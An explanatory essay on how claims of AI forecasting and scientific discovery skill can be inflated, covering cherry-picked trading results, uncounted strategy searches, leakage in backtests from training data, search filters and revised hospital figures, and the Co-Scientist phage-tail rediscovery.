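Trading profits are easy to select, even though they look like an objective measure of foresight. At a conference in June 2026, Alexander met the founder of an AI forecasting company, who said its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander believed both founders but allowed that the second result could be luck. Some real skill is plausible, since the Forecasting Research Institute reported soon afterwards that the best systems were level with superforecasters.

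The two claims differ in how easily luck could explain them. In a fair betting game, no strategy can have more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. If the chance were higher, the average player would end up with more than $35, so the game would not be fair. Fees make the chance smaller. Tens of thousands of people would have had to try before one such success became likely, and there are far fewer AI forecasting companies than that.

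Luck is therefore a poor explanation if the story is complete. The account's history would show whether the story leaves out later deposits or other accounts that failed, and whether the profits came from forecasting or from something else, such as reacting to news faster than other traders.

A 25% lead over the stock market is much less remarkable. Suppose the yearly results of such portfolios vary by luck with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A manager without skill then has about a 5% chance of a lead that large in a given year. Among 20 such managers, there is a 64% chance that at least one has such a lead, and that manager is the one who would have a success to present at a conference. The founder also said that the system had beaten Kalshi and a rival market, Polymarket, by similar margins. Luck would be a much less plausible explanation for all these results if they were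 independent.

To tell whether the chosen bot was skilled or survived by luck, an outsider needs to know how many bots the company started, what trades each one made, and how the chosen bot did after it was chosen.

A complete count can look very different from the success stories. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reported on 3,505 accounts in which copies of a language model traded cryptocurrency with users' real money for 21 days. Only 16.2% finished with a profit, and the median account ended with 49% of its starting value. More than 550 owners could still truthfully have posted that their AI had made money.

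High fees of 2.3% per trade explain some of these losses. The company's second fleet traded mostly with simulated money and paid far lower fees. In one week in August, 15% of its active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of human traders. The humans came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders.

Searching through subgroups is another way to find a winner. Among the 87 owners in the first fleet who never used the chat function, 41% made a profit. Chatting with the bot may do harm, or this group may just be the best of many that somebody could have examined. Barton and colleagues twice announced that they had found the only profitable type of agent, then withdrew both claims after checking which dates the trades covered.

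Full trading records matter because a selected figure can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. The six also traded real money on Polymarket, and four newer models traded simulated money on both markets for three days. Someone who wanted good news could still have taken these figures from the results:

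| True statement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| An early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on Kalshi on 6 February | It was down 20.0% by 9 March |
| The same model won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket | It made only 18 trades there and lost 1.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% on Polymarket in three days | The money was simulated, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06% in the same three days |

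A trader can win most bets and still lose money by paying too much for them. Someone who pays 80 cents each for contracts worth $1 if they win, but wins only 71.4% of the time, loses an average of 8.6 cents per contract.

The Kalshi test also shows that a model picked for its early results can do worse afterwards. Grok 4.20 was in first place on 14 February, with a loss of 4.4%. Over the next 23 days its loss grew to 20.0%, and another model overtook it. During those weeks, a version of Grok 4.20 was repeating the correct date for the attack on Iran. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the losses are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

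### How many strategies did the AI try?

Research papers on AI trading also often omit the number of strategies tried. An AI system can invent and test dozens of strategies before its user sees one, and the user may never learn how many failed. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examined 75 papers that test AI trading systems on market data. Of these, 39 (52%) did not discuss how many strategies the researchers had tried, and only seven (9%) adjusted their results for that number.

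Another 23 papers gave a count, but in 13 of them it was the number of times the researchers had repeated one strategy with different random settings. This measures how much the results vary between runs, not how many other strategies they tried and dropped. Before the audit, Zhang, who sells research tools in this area, had predicted that fewer than 10% of papers would disclose the number of tries. Even on the stricter reading, 23% did.

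Researchers can also leave out misses when they choose which stocks to test. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) criticises studies that test AI investors on a handful of famous companies such as Tesla and Amazon. We now know that those shares did very well, so almost any strategy that bought and held them would look good. A fair list would include companies that seemed just as promising at the time but later went bankrupt.

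*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) presents a system that records every strategy an AI tries and raises the standard of proof as the number of strategies grows. It uses the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. Suppose the Sharpe ratios of worthless strategies vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of ten will have a ratio of about 0.8 on average, and the best of 100 about 1.3. A ratio of 1.2 would be good evidence for a strategy chosen in advance, but it is lower than the best of 100 worthless strategies would reach on average by luck.

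Two language models searched for strategies in this system, with up to 100 candidates in a search, and none of their strategies passed all the tests. Simple passive investments did pass, so the standard could be met. However, Gencay calculates that confirming a moderate advantage in a strategy that trades infrequently can take decades of data, so some of the rejected strategies may have had a small advantage. Counting tries also does not guard against leakage. A strategy that Gencay deliberately allowed to see future prices passed every statistical test.

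### A full count of psychic predictions

People who publish predictions every year rarely publish their misses. *The Great Australian Psychic Prediction Project* (Saunders, 2021) describes how a group of sceptics tried to count both the hits and the misses. Over 12 years, volunteers collected more than 3,800 predictions that 207 self-described psychics and astrologers had published in Australia for the years 2000 to 2020. The volunteers searched magazines page by page, as well as newspapers, broadcasts and websites, and looked up what had happened.

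They judged 53% of the predictions wrong, 19% too vague, 15% "expected" and 11% correct, and could not settle the other 2%. "Expected" predictions came true but were obvious, such as one that a well-known American comedian would die. The correct 11% were roughly 420 predictions, enough to print a list of 20 impressive hits for each of the 21 years.

The psychic Kerry Kulkens predicted that terrorists would attack major American cities in 2001. The prediction looks extraordinary on its own, but it is one of 213 by Kulkens in the collection, and only ten of those were correct. If each of the 213 had just a 1% chance of fitting some dramatic event, at least one would do so 88% of the time.

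Kulkens and her daughter also scored their own predictions on a website and gave themselves about 75%. They marked as correct a prediction that antigravity would be used to lift heavy objects. In 2020 another psychic claimed on television to have foreseen the COVID-19 pandemic in an email from 2016. The programme showed four points from the email, including one about more people getting sick, but not the email itself, so viewers could not tell what else the psychic had predicted in it.

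The project has weaknesses of its own. The judges were mostly sceptics who knew that the predictions came from psychics, and they looked up the outcomes before giving their verdicts. Saunders settled the disputed cases. For comparison, he and seven volunteers made 162 predictions for 2017 and got 27.2% right, but they chose what to predict and may have picked easier events than the psychics did. Their rate is not a true chance baseline, and Saunders treats it only as a talking point.

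Even with every miss on record, the size of the gap depends on which predictions go into the total:

| Way of counting | Psychics | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all predictions | 11% | 27% |
| Correct, as a share of those judged correct or wrong | 17% | 31% |
| Correct or expected, leaving out vague and unknown ones | 33% | 38% |

The psychics do worse on all three counts, but the gap ranges from 5 to 16 percentage points. Saunders published the whole breakdown, so readers can calculate each version themselves.

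## Backtests: when the answer reaches the system being tested

If a developer tests a change to a forecasting system on questions about the next three months, it takes three months to find out whether the change helped. By then, a newer model may have replaced the one under test. A backtest can give a result within hours. Paleka and colleagues accept that developers need this speed to try out ideas and compare new models.

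The drawback is leakage, which can give a system a good score even if the judges are outcome-blind and count every miss.

### Questions that give away the answer

Sometimes the outcome leaks through the choice of questions. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer used the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so if she had still been alive in 2025, the question would have been unresolved and left out of the test. Given the 2025 test date, a model can answer "no" without any information about her health.

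Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can grade the answer only if the discovery has already happened, so the answer must be yes.

Published question sets contain such giveaways. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues tested models on questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could be settled that early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this set had been settled early, so they required no forecasting. In a 2025 set by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

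If even 10% of the questions are trivial, a forecaster that averages a Brier score of 0.20 on the ordinary questions and gets the trivial ones exactly right will average 0.18 overall. That improvement is about twice what search added to the system of Alur and colleagues. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the date of the test. The question about the Queen has met this condition since April 2026, although any current model will have been trained on reports of her death in 2022.

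Questions written after the event are harder to repair. Developers often have a language model write them from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One question in a set by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the set is too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective. Even weak classifiers (simple sorting programs) got over 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions. Dai and colleagues had added altered questions with the opposite answer, but this only partly fixed the problem.

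Writing questions after the event also leaves some out. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters soon stop writing about it, so a program that generates questions from later news is unlikely to include one about the company's revenue that autumn. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero. A forecaster that always assumes companies will survive may therefore score better in the backtest than it would have live.

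### Training text from after the cutoff

Researchers usually choose questions settled after a model's knowledge cutoff so that it won't have learned the outcomes in training. But companies publish cutoff dates to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, and the dates don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The cutoff may apply only to the main body of training text. Companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and ratings collected after the cutoff can include some information about later events.

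OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. Paleka and colleagues asked the model when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met that year, and it replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which had been announced only on 8 November. They acknowledge that the model could have guessed the date, because newspapers in October were already discussing a possible November visit.

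A model's system prompt can leak news too. Anthropic reportedly told Claude in its app that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Developers can also cause leakage by training a forecaster on old questions. A model that has learned who won an election can make a good guess at who won the earlier primary, which may be one of the test questions.

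A safer rule is to use only questions settled after the model's release. But the newest models have very few such questions, and a fair comparison of several models has to wait until enough questions have been settled after the newest one's release.

### Telling a model to forget

If a model could ignore what it knows, researchers could test it on decades of old questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this idea on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 had been settled before the models' earliest cutoff and 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about equally well on the old and new questions.

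The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. The remaining difference in Brier score was 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three reasoning models, which their developers had trained to work through problems at length. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because wars and elections get so much coverage. Fischhoff's students had a similar problem when he asked them to answer as if they had not read the ending.

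Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably catch this. When the models also had to explain their forecasts, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no reference to later events, but these models' scores still showed a gap of 0.097, larger than before.

Some leaks were easy to see. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, it answered 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the new membership. It then got a similar question from after its cutoff, about whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. It answered 67%, based on the average rate of signings. No country signed, but the method was sound for a model that didn't know the outcome.

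Human forecasters on Metaculus did almost equally well on both groups of questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the old ones and 0.243 on the new ones. The models averaged 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones. This suggests that the models' scores did not worsen simply because the newer questions were harder.

The other check used questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text runs to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 on them (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training text ends in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23, so DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions is unlikely to be due to skill.

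Evaluators can look for the same pattern in other backtests by plotting a model's scores by date. If the scores suddenly get worse at the model's training cutoff, the earlier ones probably partly reflect outcomes the model saw in training. Researchers can avoid the problem by training models only on old text, but those models differ from the systems people use.

### Search results from the future

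A model with no memory of an event can still look it up. Most backtests try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited two of these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of about 390 Metaculus questions, they searched for pages from before the day the question opened and collected roughly 100. A language model then checked every page for later information.

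| What the audit found | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave strong evidence of the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer directly | 41% | 55% |

One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a database of missile tests that had gone online in 2017, though its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose own text was harmless, but the list of related stories beside it included one on a launch in December 2023.

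Checking the date printed on a page can still let later information through. One page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also give the answer away. For a question on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and included no war.

To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The open model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only clean pages. With only the pages that gave strong evidence or the answer itself, it scored 0.108.

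The last figure is close to a worst case. In an ordinary backtest, the model would have had to find about five leaky pages among more than 70 clean ones, and many questions have no page with the answer. As a rough estimate, a system that scores 0.108 on the 41% of questions with such a page and 0.242 on the rest would average about 0.19. A developer could easily mistake that score for a major advance in forecasting.

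Search rankings can leak information even if every page is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently in the results. Few people outside the field had heard of it then, but it became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who saw those results in a backtest would have a hint that virology in Wuhan was about to matter.

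Deleting pages that obviously contain later news removes some leaks but can create another bias. A page may have contained a mistaken report before its editors updated it, and that report would have misled a forecaster at the time. If the page is deleted, the system being tested can't be misled by it.

### How much leakage is too much?

Leakage does not always explain a good result. Alur and colleagues, whose system matched superforecasters in a backtest, were unusually thorough in checking whether leakage explained theirs. Their example of leakage is a question on whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. Even a search for an analysis of Google's shares may return an article that mentions the later price.

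They had a language model flag search responses that seemed to contain later information, then checked 502 responses by hand. From this they estimated that about 1.65% of all search results leaked later information. The audit of Google and DuckDuckGo found far higher rates, probably in part because El Lahib and colleagues examined whole pages, including sidebars, while this check covered short extracts and cited passages.

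They then tested their result in two ways. In one test, they removed every flagged response, although about 80% of the flags were false alarms. In the other, they replaced the forecast with 0.5 on any question with five or more flags, as if the system had no skill there. They concluded that their results were sound.

The first test is weaker than it sounds, because the model missed nine of the 25 leaks that the hand check found. A rate of 1.65% is also less reassuring for a system that reads many results per question. If leaks were independent, a forecast based on 20 results would have a 28% chance of including at least one. In practice, leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and the second test is well suited to catching those. The system's live forecasts, which could not leak, also supported the result, but they covered only 64 markets. Leakage probably explains little of this result,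 though the evidence doesn't rule out a small effect.

Alur and colleagues also blocked the main prediction-market sites, because other people's forecasts, like outcomes, can leak to the system being tested. On one set of questions, giving the system the market price improved its Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075. If a model has found the crowd's estimate, matching the crowd is very little evidence of its own forecasting skill.

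### ERA and the revised hospital figures

Statistics change after the event too. Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many financial databases no longer include the original figures. A trading system tested on those databases would get a warning that no investor had at the time.

Revised figures also affected a prominent claim about AI forecasting. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA. A language model writes a program for a scientific task, ERA runs and scores it, and the model rewrites it to get a better score. ERA keeps earlier versions so it can return to one when improvements stall. In each COVID-19 run, ERA tried 2,000 versions.

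The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories from dozens of research teams. The forecasts cover the current week and the next three. The CDC combines them into an ensemble, which has historically been the benchmark.

Each forecast consists of ranges, such as one that should contain the true number 50% of the time and one that should contain it 95% of the time. The weighted interval score penalises a range for its width and for how far the true number falls outside it. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best by giving ranges that match their real uncertainty.

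Aygün and colleagues replayed the 2024/25 season. For each period, ERA chose the program that had done best over the previous six weeks and used it to forecast the weeks that followed. Its average score was 25.9, against 29.1 for the ensemble, an 11% improvement. The researchers called this a "rigorous retrospective study", and Nature published the paper in May 2026.

However, ERA had worked from the hospital figures as they stood on 1 May 2025. Hospitals often report late or correct their numbers. For example, a state might report 100 admissions for the last week of December and revise that to 160 by May. Teams forecasting in December would have started from 100, while ERA would have started from 160. ERA was not given the figures for the weeks it had to predict, but it had much more accurate figures for where the epidemic stood when those weeks began. Aygün and colleagues noted in their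 methods section that they ignored such differences.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured what this was worth. They sorted the forecasts, one for each state and week, by how much the last available figure had later changed:

| Later change in the last available figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's advantage over the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
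| Up to 1% | 20% | None |
| 1–5% | 21% | 8% |
| 5–10% | 20% | 5% |
| 10–25% | 22% | 10% |
| More than 25% | 18% | 31% |

The nine forecasts with the largest data revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the advantage. On those nine, ERA's average score was 88 and the ensemble's was 189. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of the advantage, because holiday figures are especially unreliable at first.

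Bracher and Funk's conclusion that leakage explains virtually all of ERA's lead may be slightly too strong. ERA was still 6% ahead on forecasts where the admissions figure later changed by no more than 10%, which were about three fifths of the total, and 2% ahead where it changed by no more than ten admissions. Those small revisions may have produced these leads, or ERA may have been slightly more skilful than the ensemble. Rerunning ERA on the figures available each week would test this more directly than sorting its existing forecasts. Still, there is no good evidence for an 11% lead, though Bracher and Funk consider it impressive that ERA matched the ensemble.

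By then Google had started a live test. According to Google Research (2026), it began sending weekly flu forecasts to the CDC in November 2025 and later added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). In February the CDC (2026) published a file of flu forecasts that includes Google's entry, so there is an official record of forecasts made before the outcomes were known.

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that Google's forecasts "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) add in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for each disease. Google is not an entirely independent source, and Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19,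 was a consultant on the project and co-wrote the first paper. But the teams submitted their forecasts in advance, so others can recalculate the scores. Bracher and Funk accept that the live result is convincing.

This success doesn't validate the 11%. The developers had changed the method substantially, combining many programs instead of choosing one, and a forecaster's standing can vary a lot between seasons. Leakage removes a reason to believe a system has skill, but it isn't evidence that the system lacks skill. Anyone who had dismissed ERA because of the faulty backtest would have been wrong about what its successor could do.

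### Frozen archives

A backtest of hospital forecasts can avoid this leak by using saved copies of the data as they stood each week. Such copies exist for many health statistics. Bracher and Funk prefer live tests, and ask anyone who runs a backtest to reconstruct the original figures carefully.

Researchers can freeze text in the same way. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays old questions from the prediction market Polymarket and lets models search only a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. For each question, the archive returns only items created before a chosen moment. Researchers can compare the models' forecasts with the market's price at that moment, which is a human forecast based on the public information of the time.

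With the archive sealed, search still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B improved the most in relative terms, with its score falling 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. Search worsened forecasts on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would reach number one on the Billboard chart. Nearly all the answers were no, and models without search tended to predict that. Models with search found fans' enthusiastic posts and treated them as evidence.

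The sealed archive is better than a date filter, but the outcomes still influenced the choice of questions. A language model that was given each market's outcome searched the archive for evidence and rated how strongly it supported that outcome. Ye and colleagues kept only the markets rated "strong", because they wanted questions where search could help. So they tested search mostly on questions where they already knew it would turn up evidence for the right answer. The result is good evidence that models can use relevant posts when these exist, but it probably overstates how much search would help on questions chosen without knowing the answers.

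They also balanced the outcomes. About 83% of the settled markets had ended in "no", but the final set of 216 was split almost evenly. A forecaster who knew the usual rate and always said 17% would have a Brier score of 0.14 on the full pool and a worse score of 0.35 on the balanced set. Balancing stops a model from scoring well by always saying no, but it also gives worse scores to forecasters who rely on the usual rate, which works well in real markets.

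A frozen archive doesn't stop a model from remembering answers from its training data. Ye and colleagues dealt with this by using small open models that were older than the test questions. Testing a model released in late 2026 would require newer markets, but the archive ends in January 2026. Unless someone extends it, the model would have to forecast from news that is almost a year old.

The archive may also contain a subtler leak. Ye and colleagues dropped posts with a voting score below 5, and readers may have cast some of those votes after the cutoff. If readers reward posts that turn out to be right, the remaining posts will be slightly more accurate, on average, than those available at the cutoff.

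Other frozen archives can also let in later information. El Lahib and colleagues describe one by the company FutureSearch that returns only pages saved before each question was settled but uses today's Google to rank them, so the order of the results can still reflect what became important later.

Backtests remain useful for rejecting ideas, because most leaks raise a system's score. If a system cannot beat a simple baseline even with leaked information, it is unlikely to do so in live forecasting. Using backtests to choose the best of many versions is riskier. If a developer tries 50 search strategies on a leaky backtest, the top scorer may be the one that finds the most leaked information.

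## Rediscovery tests: reproducing findings the examiner already knows

In a rediscovery test, an examiner asks an AI system for a result that the examiner knows and the system supposedly does not, such as a laboratory finding awaiting publication. It is a kind of backtest for science. The test often consists of a single question, so one leaked answer can decide the outcome.

Rediscovery tests give quick results. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025) that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate. If a laboratory has already done the experiments, an examiner can check the system's answer in an afternoon.

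The value of a correct answer depends on three questions:

- Was the answer absent from the system's training text, search results and supplied documents?
- Did the prompt point to it?
- Did the examiner fix a matching rule before reading what the system wrote?

### Co-Scientist and the virus tails

The best-known rediscovery test concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage keeps its DNA in a protein shell, the capsid, and uses a tail to attach to a bacterium and inject the DNA. A tail usually fits only one species of bacteria, or even one strain.

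Bacteria also carry stretches of DNA that travel between cells by using parts of phages. One family of these, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own capsids but needs a phage's tail. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different bacteria, including one that occurred in seven species. This was puzzling if each tail fits only one species.

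*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) presents the team's solution. Infected cells release cf-PICI capsids without tails. Outside the cell, the capsids pick up spare tails from phages that infect other species, and the tail determines which species the DNA can enter. To test this, the team mixed tailless capsids from *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with tails from *E. coli* phages.

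Before publishing, the team put the problem to Google's Co-Scientist. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the system as a group of agents based on the Gemini language model. Some propose hypotheses, others criticise them or rank them in a tournament of simulated debates, and others revise the best ones. Levey reports in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the Imperial team chose a question it had already answered because new answers might take years to validate.

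The question was how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, which widens the range of bacteria they can enter.

### How much was already in print

Penadés was so stunned that he emailed Google to check whether his computer had been compromised. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), which opens by retelling this story, sums up the reply as "no peeks taken". The reply concerns the team's unpublished results, but much of the answer had been public since January 2023, when Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, including Penadés, published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*. That paper reported that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only the tails from phages. *Conjecture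 Machines* doesn't mention it when retelling the story.

Co-Scientist searches the web, and the question mentioned cf-PICIs, so a search could easily have found the 2023 paper. Levey also reports that people manually submitted private documents to the system, and the paper may have been among them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in Nature in May 2026, describes the input as "only minimal background information". The input may have been short, but even a short input can include a paper's title, which can contain half of an answer.

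The main findings of the 2023 paper did not explain how an island could get from one species to another. Co-Scientist's hypothesis added that the tails can come from many different phages. This is a short step from what was known, but it explains how the islands spread between species.

The Imperial team had taken the same step. He et al. write that they investigated because they hypothesised that the capsids could join the tails of phages other than the "helper" phage that activates the island. They mention this hypothesis directly after describing one of their earlier studies. If they had already published it, even the missing step was public, but it is unclear from the passage whether they had.

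The order of events also makes it misleading to compare Co-Scientist's two days with the team's decade. If the hypothesis came first, much of the later work went into testing it by deleting genes from bacteria and phages, photographing particles under an electron microscope and measuring transfer between species. Co-Scientist did none of this testing. Google DeepMind's own account describes the hypothesis as one the team "had spent so long working to prove".

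Penadés gives a different impression in Levey's article, where he describes the hypothesis as one "that we arrived at through years of painstaking scientific research". Both accounts could be right. The team described cf-PICIs as a new family only in 2023, so the decade presumably includes earlier work on related elements, without which nobody could have asked the question. An early suggestion might still have saved the team some time, though probably not most of a decade.

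### How much the match is worth

The question as Gottweis and colleagues state it does not mention tails, so it did not give the answer away directly, but it gave Co-Scientist a well-chosen problem that was known to have a solution. Tiago Dias da Costa, who co-led the experiments, told Levey that scientists spend considerable time identifying the right questions to ask. An examiner who already has the answer has identified the right question for the system.

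The best evidence that the answer was not obvious is that other leading models failed to produce the hypothesis when the researchers tried them, according to Dolan (2025) in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. If the hypothesis were obvious from the 2023 paper, some of those models should have produced it. The strength of this evidence depends on whether they received the same documents and as many attempts as Co-Scientist. Co-Scientist generates and compares many ideas before it shows five, so a chatbot that answers once is at a disadvantage. The comparison is also out of date, since today's models are far stronger.

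Co-Scientist also deserves credit for ranking the matching hypothesis first, so Penadés did not have to pick it out of the five. Suppose there were ten plausible explanations, and an unskilled system listed five of them in random order. It would include the right one half the time but rank it first only 10% of the time. If a skilled system would rank it first half the time, the match multiplies the odds that the system is skilled by 0.50/0.10, or 5. But suppose the 2023 paper had narrowed the plausible explanations to four, all involving tails. An unskilled system would then rank the right one first 25% of the time, and the match would multiply the odds by only 2.

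The Nature paper says the hypothesis "precisely matched" the team's main discovery, while Dolan writes that it "almost perfectly mirrored" it. The people who judged the match already knew the discovery, and Gottweis and colleagues include both Google developers and the Imperial scientists. The statement that capsids interact with diverse tails fits more than one mechanism. For example, two phages might infect the same cell, and a capsid from one might pick up the other's tail before leaving. The study by He and colleagues found that capsids can pick up tails after leaving the cell. A matching rule written in advance would have settled whether an answer had to include this detail.

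Unreported failures are a smaller concern. Levey describes the first tests as the work of academics from a handful of universities, so only a few similar attempts could have gone unmentioned. The concern grows as more people use the system, and Google DeepMind says researchers from more than 100 institutions have since helped develop and test it.

The match is good evidence that Co-Scientist could combine recent papers, find a natural next step and prefer it to the alternatives. Scientists would find that useful, and Gottweis and colleagues add that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. But the match is weak evidence that the system could have worked out the theft of tails without the 2023 paper.

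### Tests where nobody knows the answer

Another experiment with Co-Scientist avoids some of these problems because its examiner did not know the answer either. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for drugs against liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Co-Scientist suggested three classes of drug target, and Peltz picked two other targets that had more support in the literature. He tested drugs aimed at all five on miniature livers grown from human stem cells. The drugs for two of Co-Scientist's three suggestions reduced the scarring, while those for Peltz's two targets did not.

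No one could have hinted at the result or read it into vague wording. But the numbers are small. If two of the five targets were going to work, picking three at random would have included both 30% of the time. The suggestions also weren't entirely new. Peltz searched more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis and found two that had directly studied vorinostat, one of the successful drugs, as a treatment.

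Tests in mathematics also avoid the judging problem, because experts can check a proof without comparing it to a known one. In February 2026 mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems that they had kept unpublished. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six within the week allowed. Using unpublished problems also guards against leaked answers, but once the problems are published, they are useless for testing any model trained on later text. The same is true of the virus tails.

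### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text written up to a certain year could be tested on rediscovering anything found since. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed such a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Developers would train a model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

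As with the virus tails, part of the answer would be in print. By the end of 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, an estimate of how far the Sun bends starlight, and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. The remaining step was much longer than Co-Scientist's. It took Einstein four more years and required the mathematics of curved spaces.

Several groups have now built models from old text, but none that could yet pass such a test. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). They trained it on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library. They compare it with Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, and GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model by Michael Hla.

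#### Measuring surprise

One way to check a cutoff is to measure how improbable later events look to the model. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. Luo and colleagues give it a sentence that describes an event and names its year, then calculate the "surprise" in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

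If a model gives an 80-byte description a probability of 2⁻⁹⁶, the surprise is 96 bits divided by 80 bytes, or 1.2 bits per byte. Less expected text gets a higher number. Talkie's developers had used a similar measure.

Luo and colleagues measured models' surprise at events from 1700 to 2025. For the models trained on old text, average surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed flat, with a slight fall for recent decades. This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work. But an average over many events can hide a few later ones that were described in the model's training text, and a rediscovery test may depend on a single event.

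#### Asking about later events

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. The strict score requires the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The lenient score requires only the information. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the answers. The table gives the results for versions trained to answer questions, where the developers had made one:

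| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events: strict | Earlier events: lenient | Later events: strict | Later events: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

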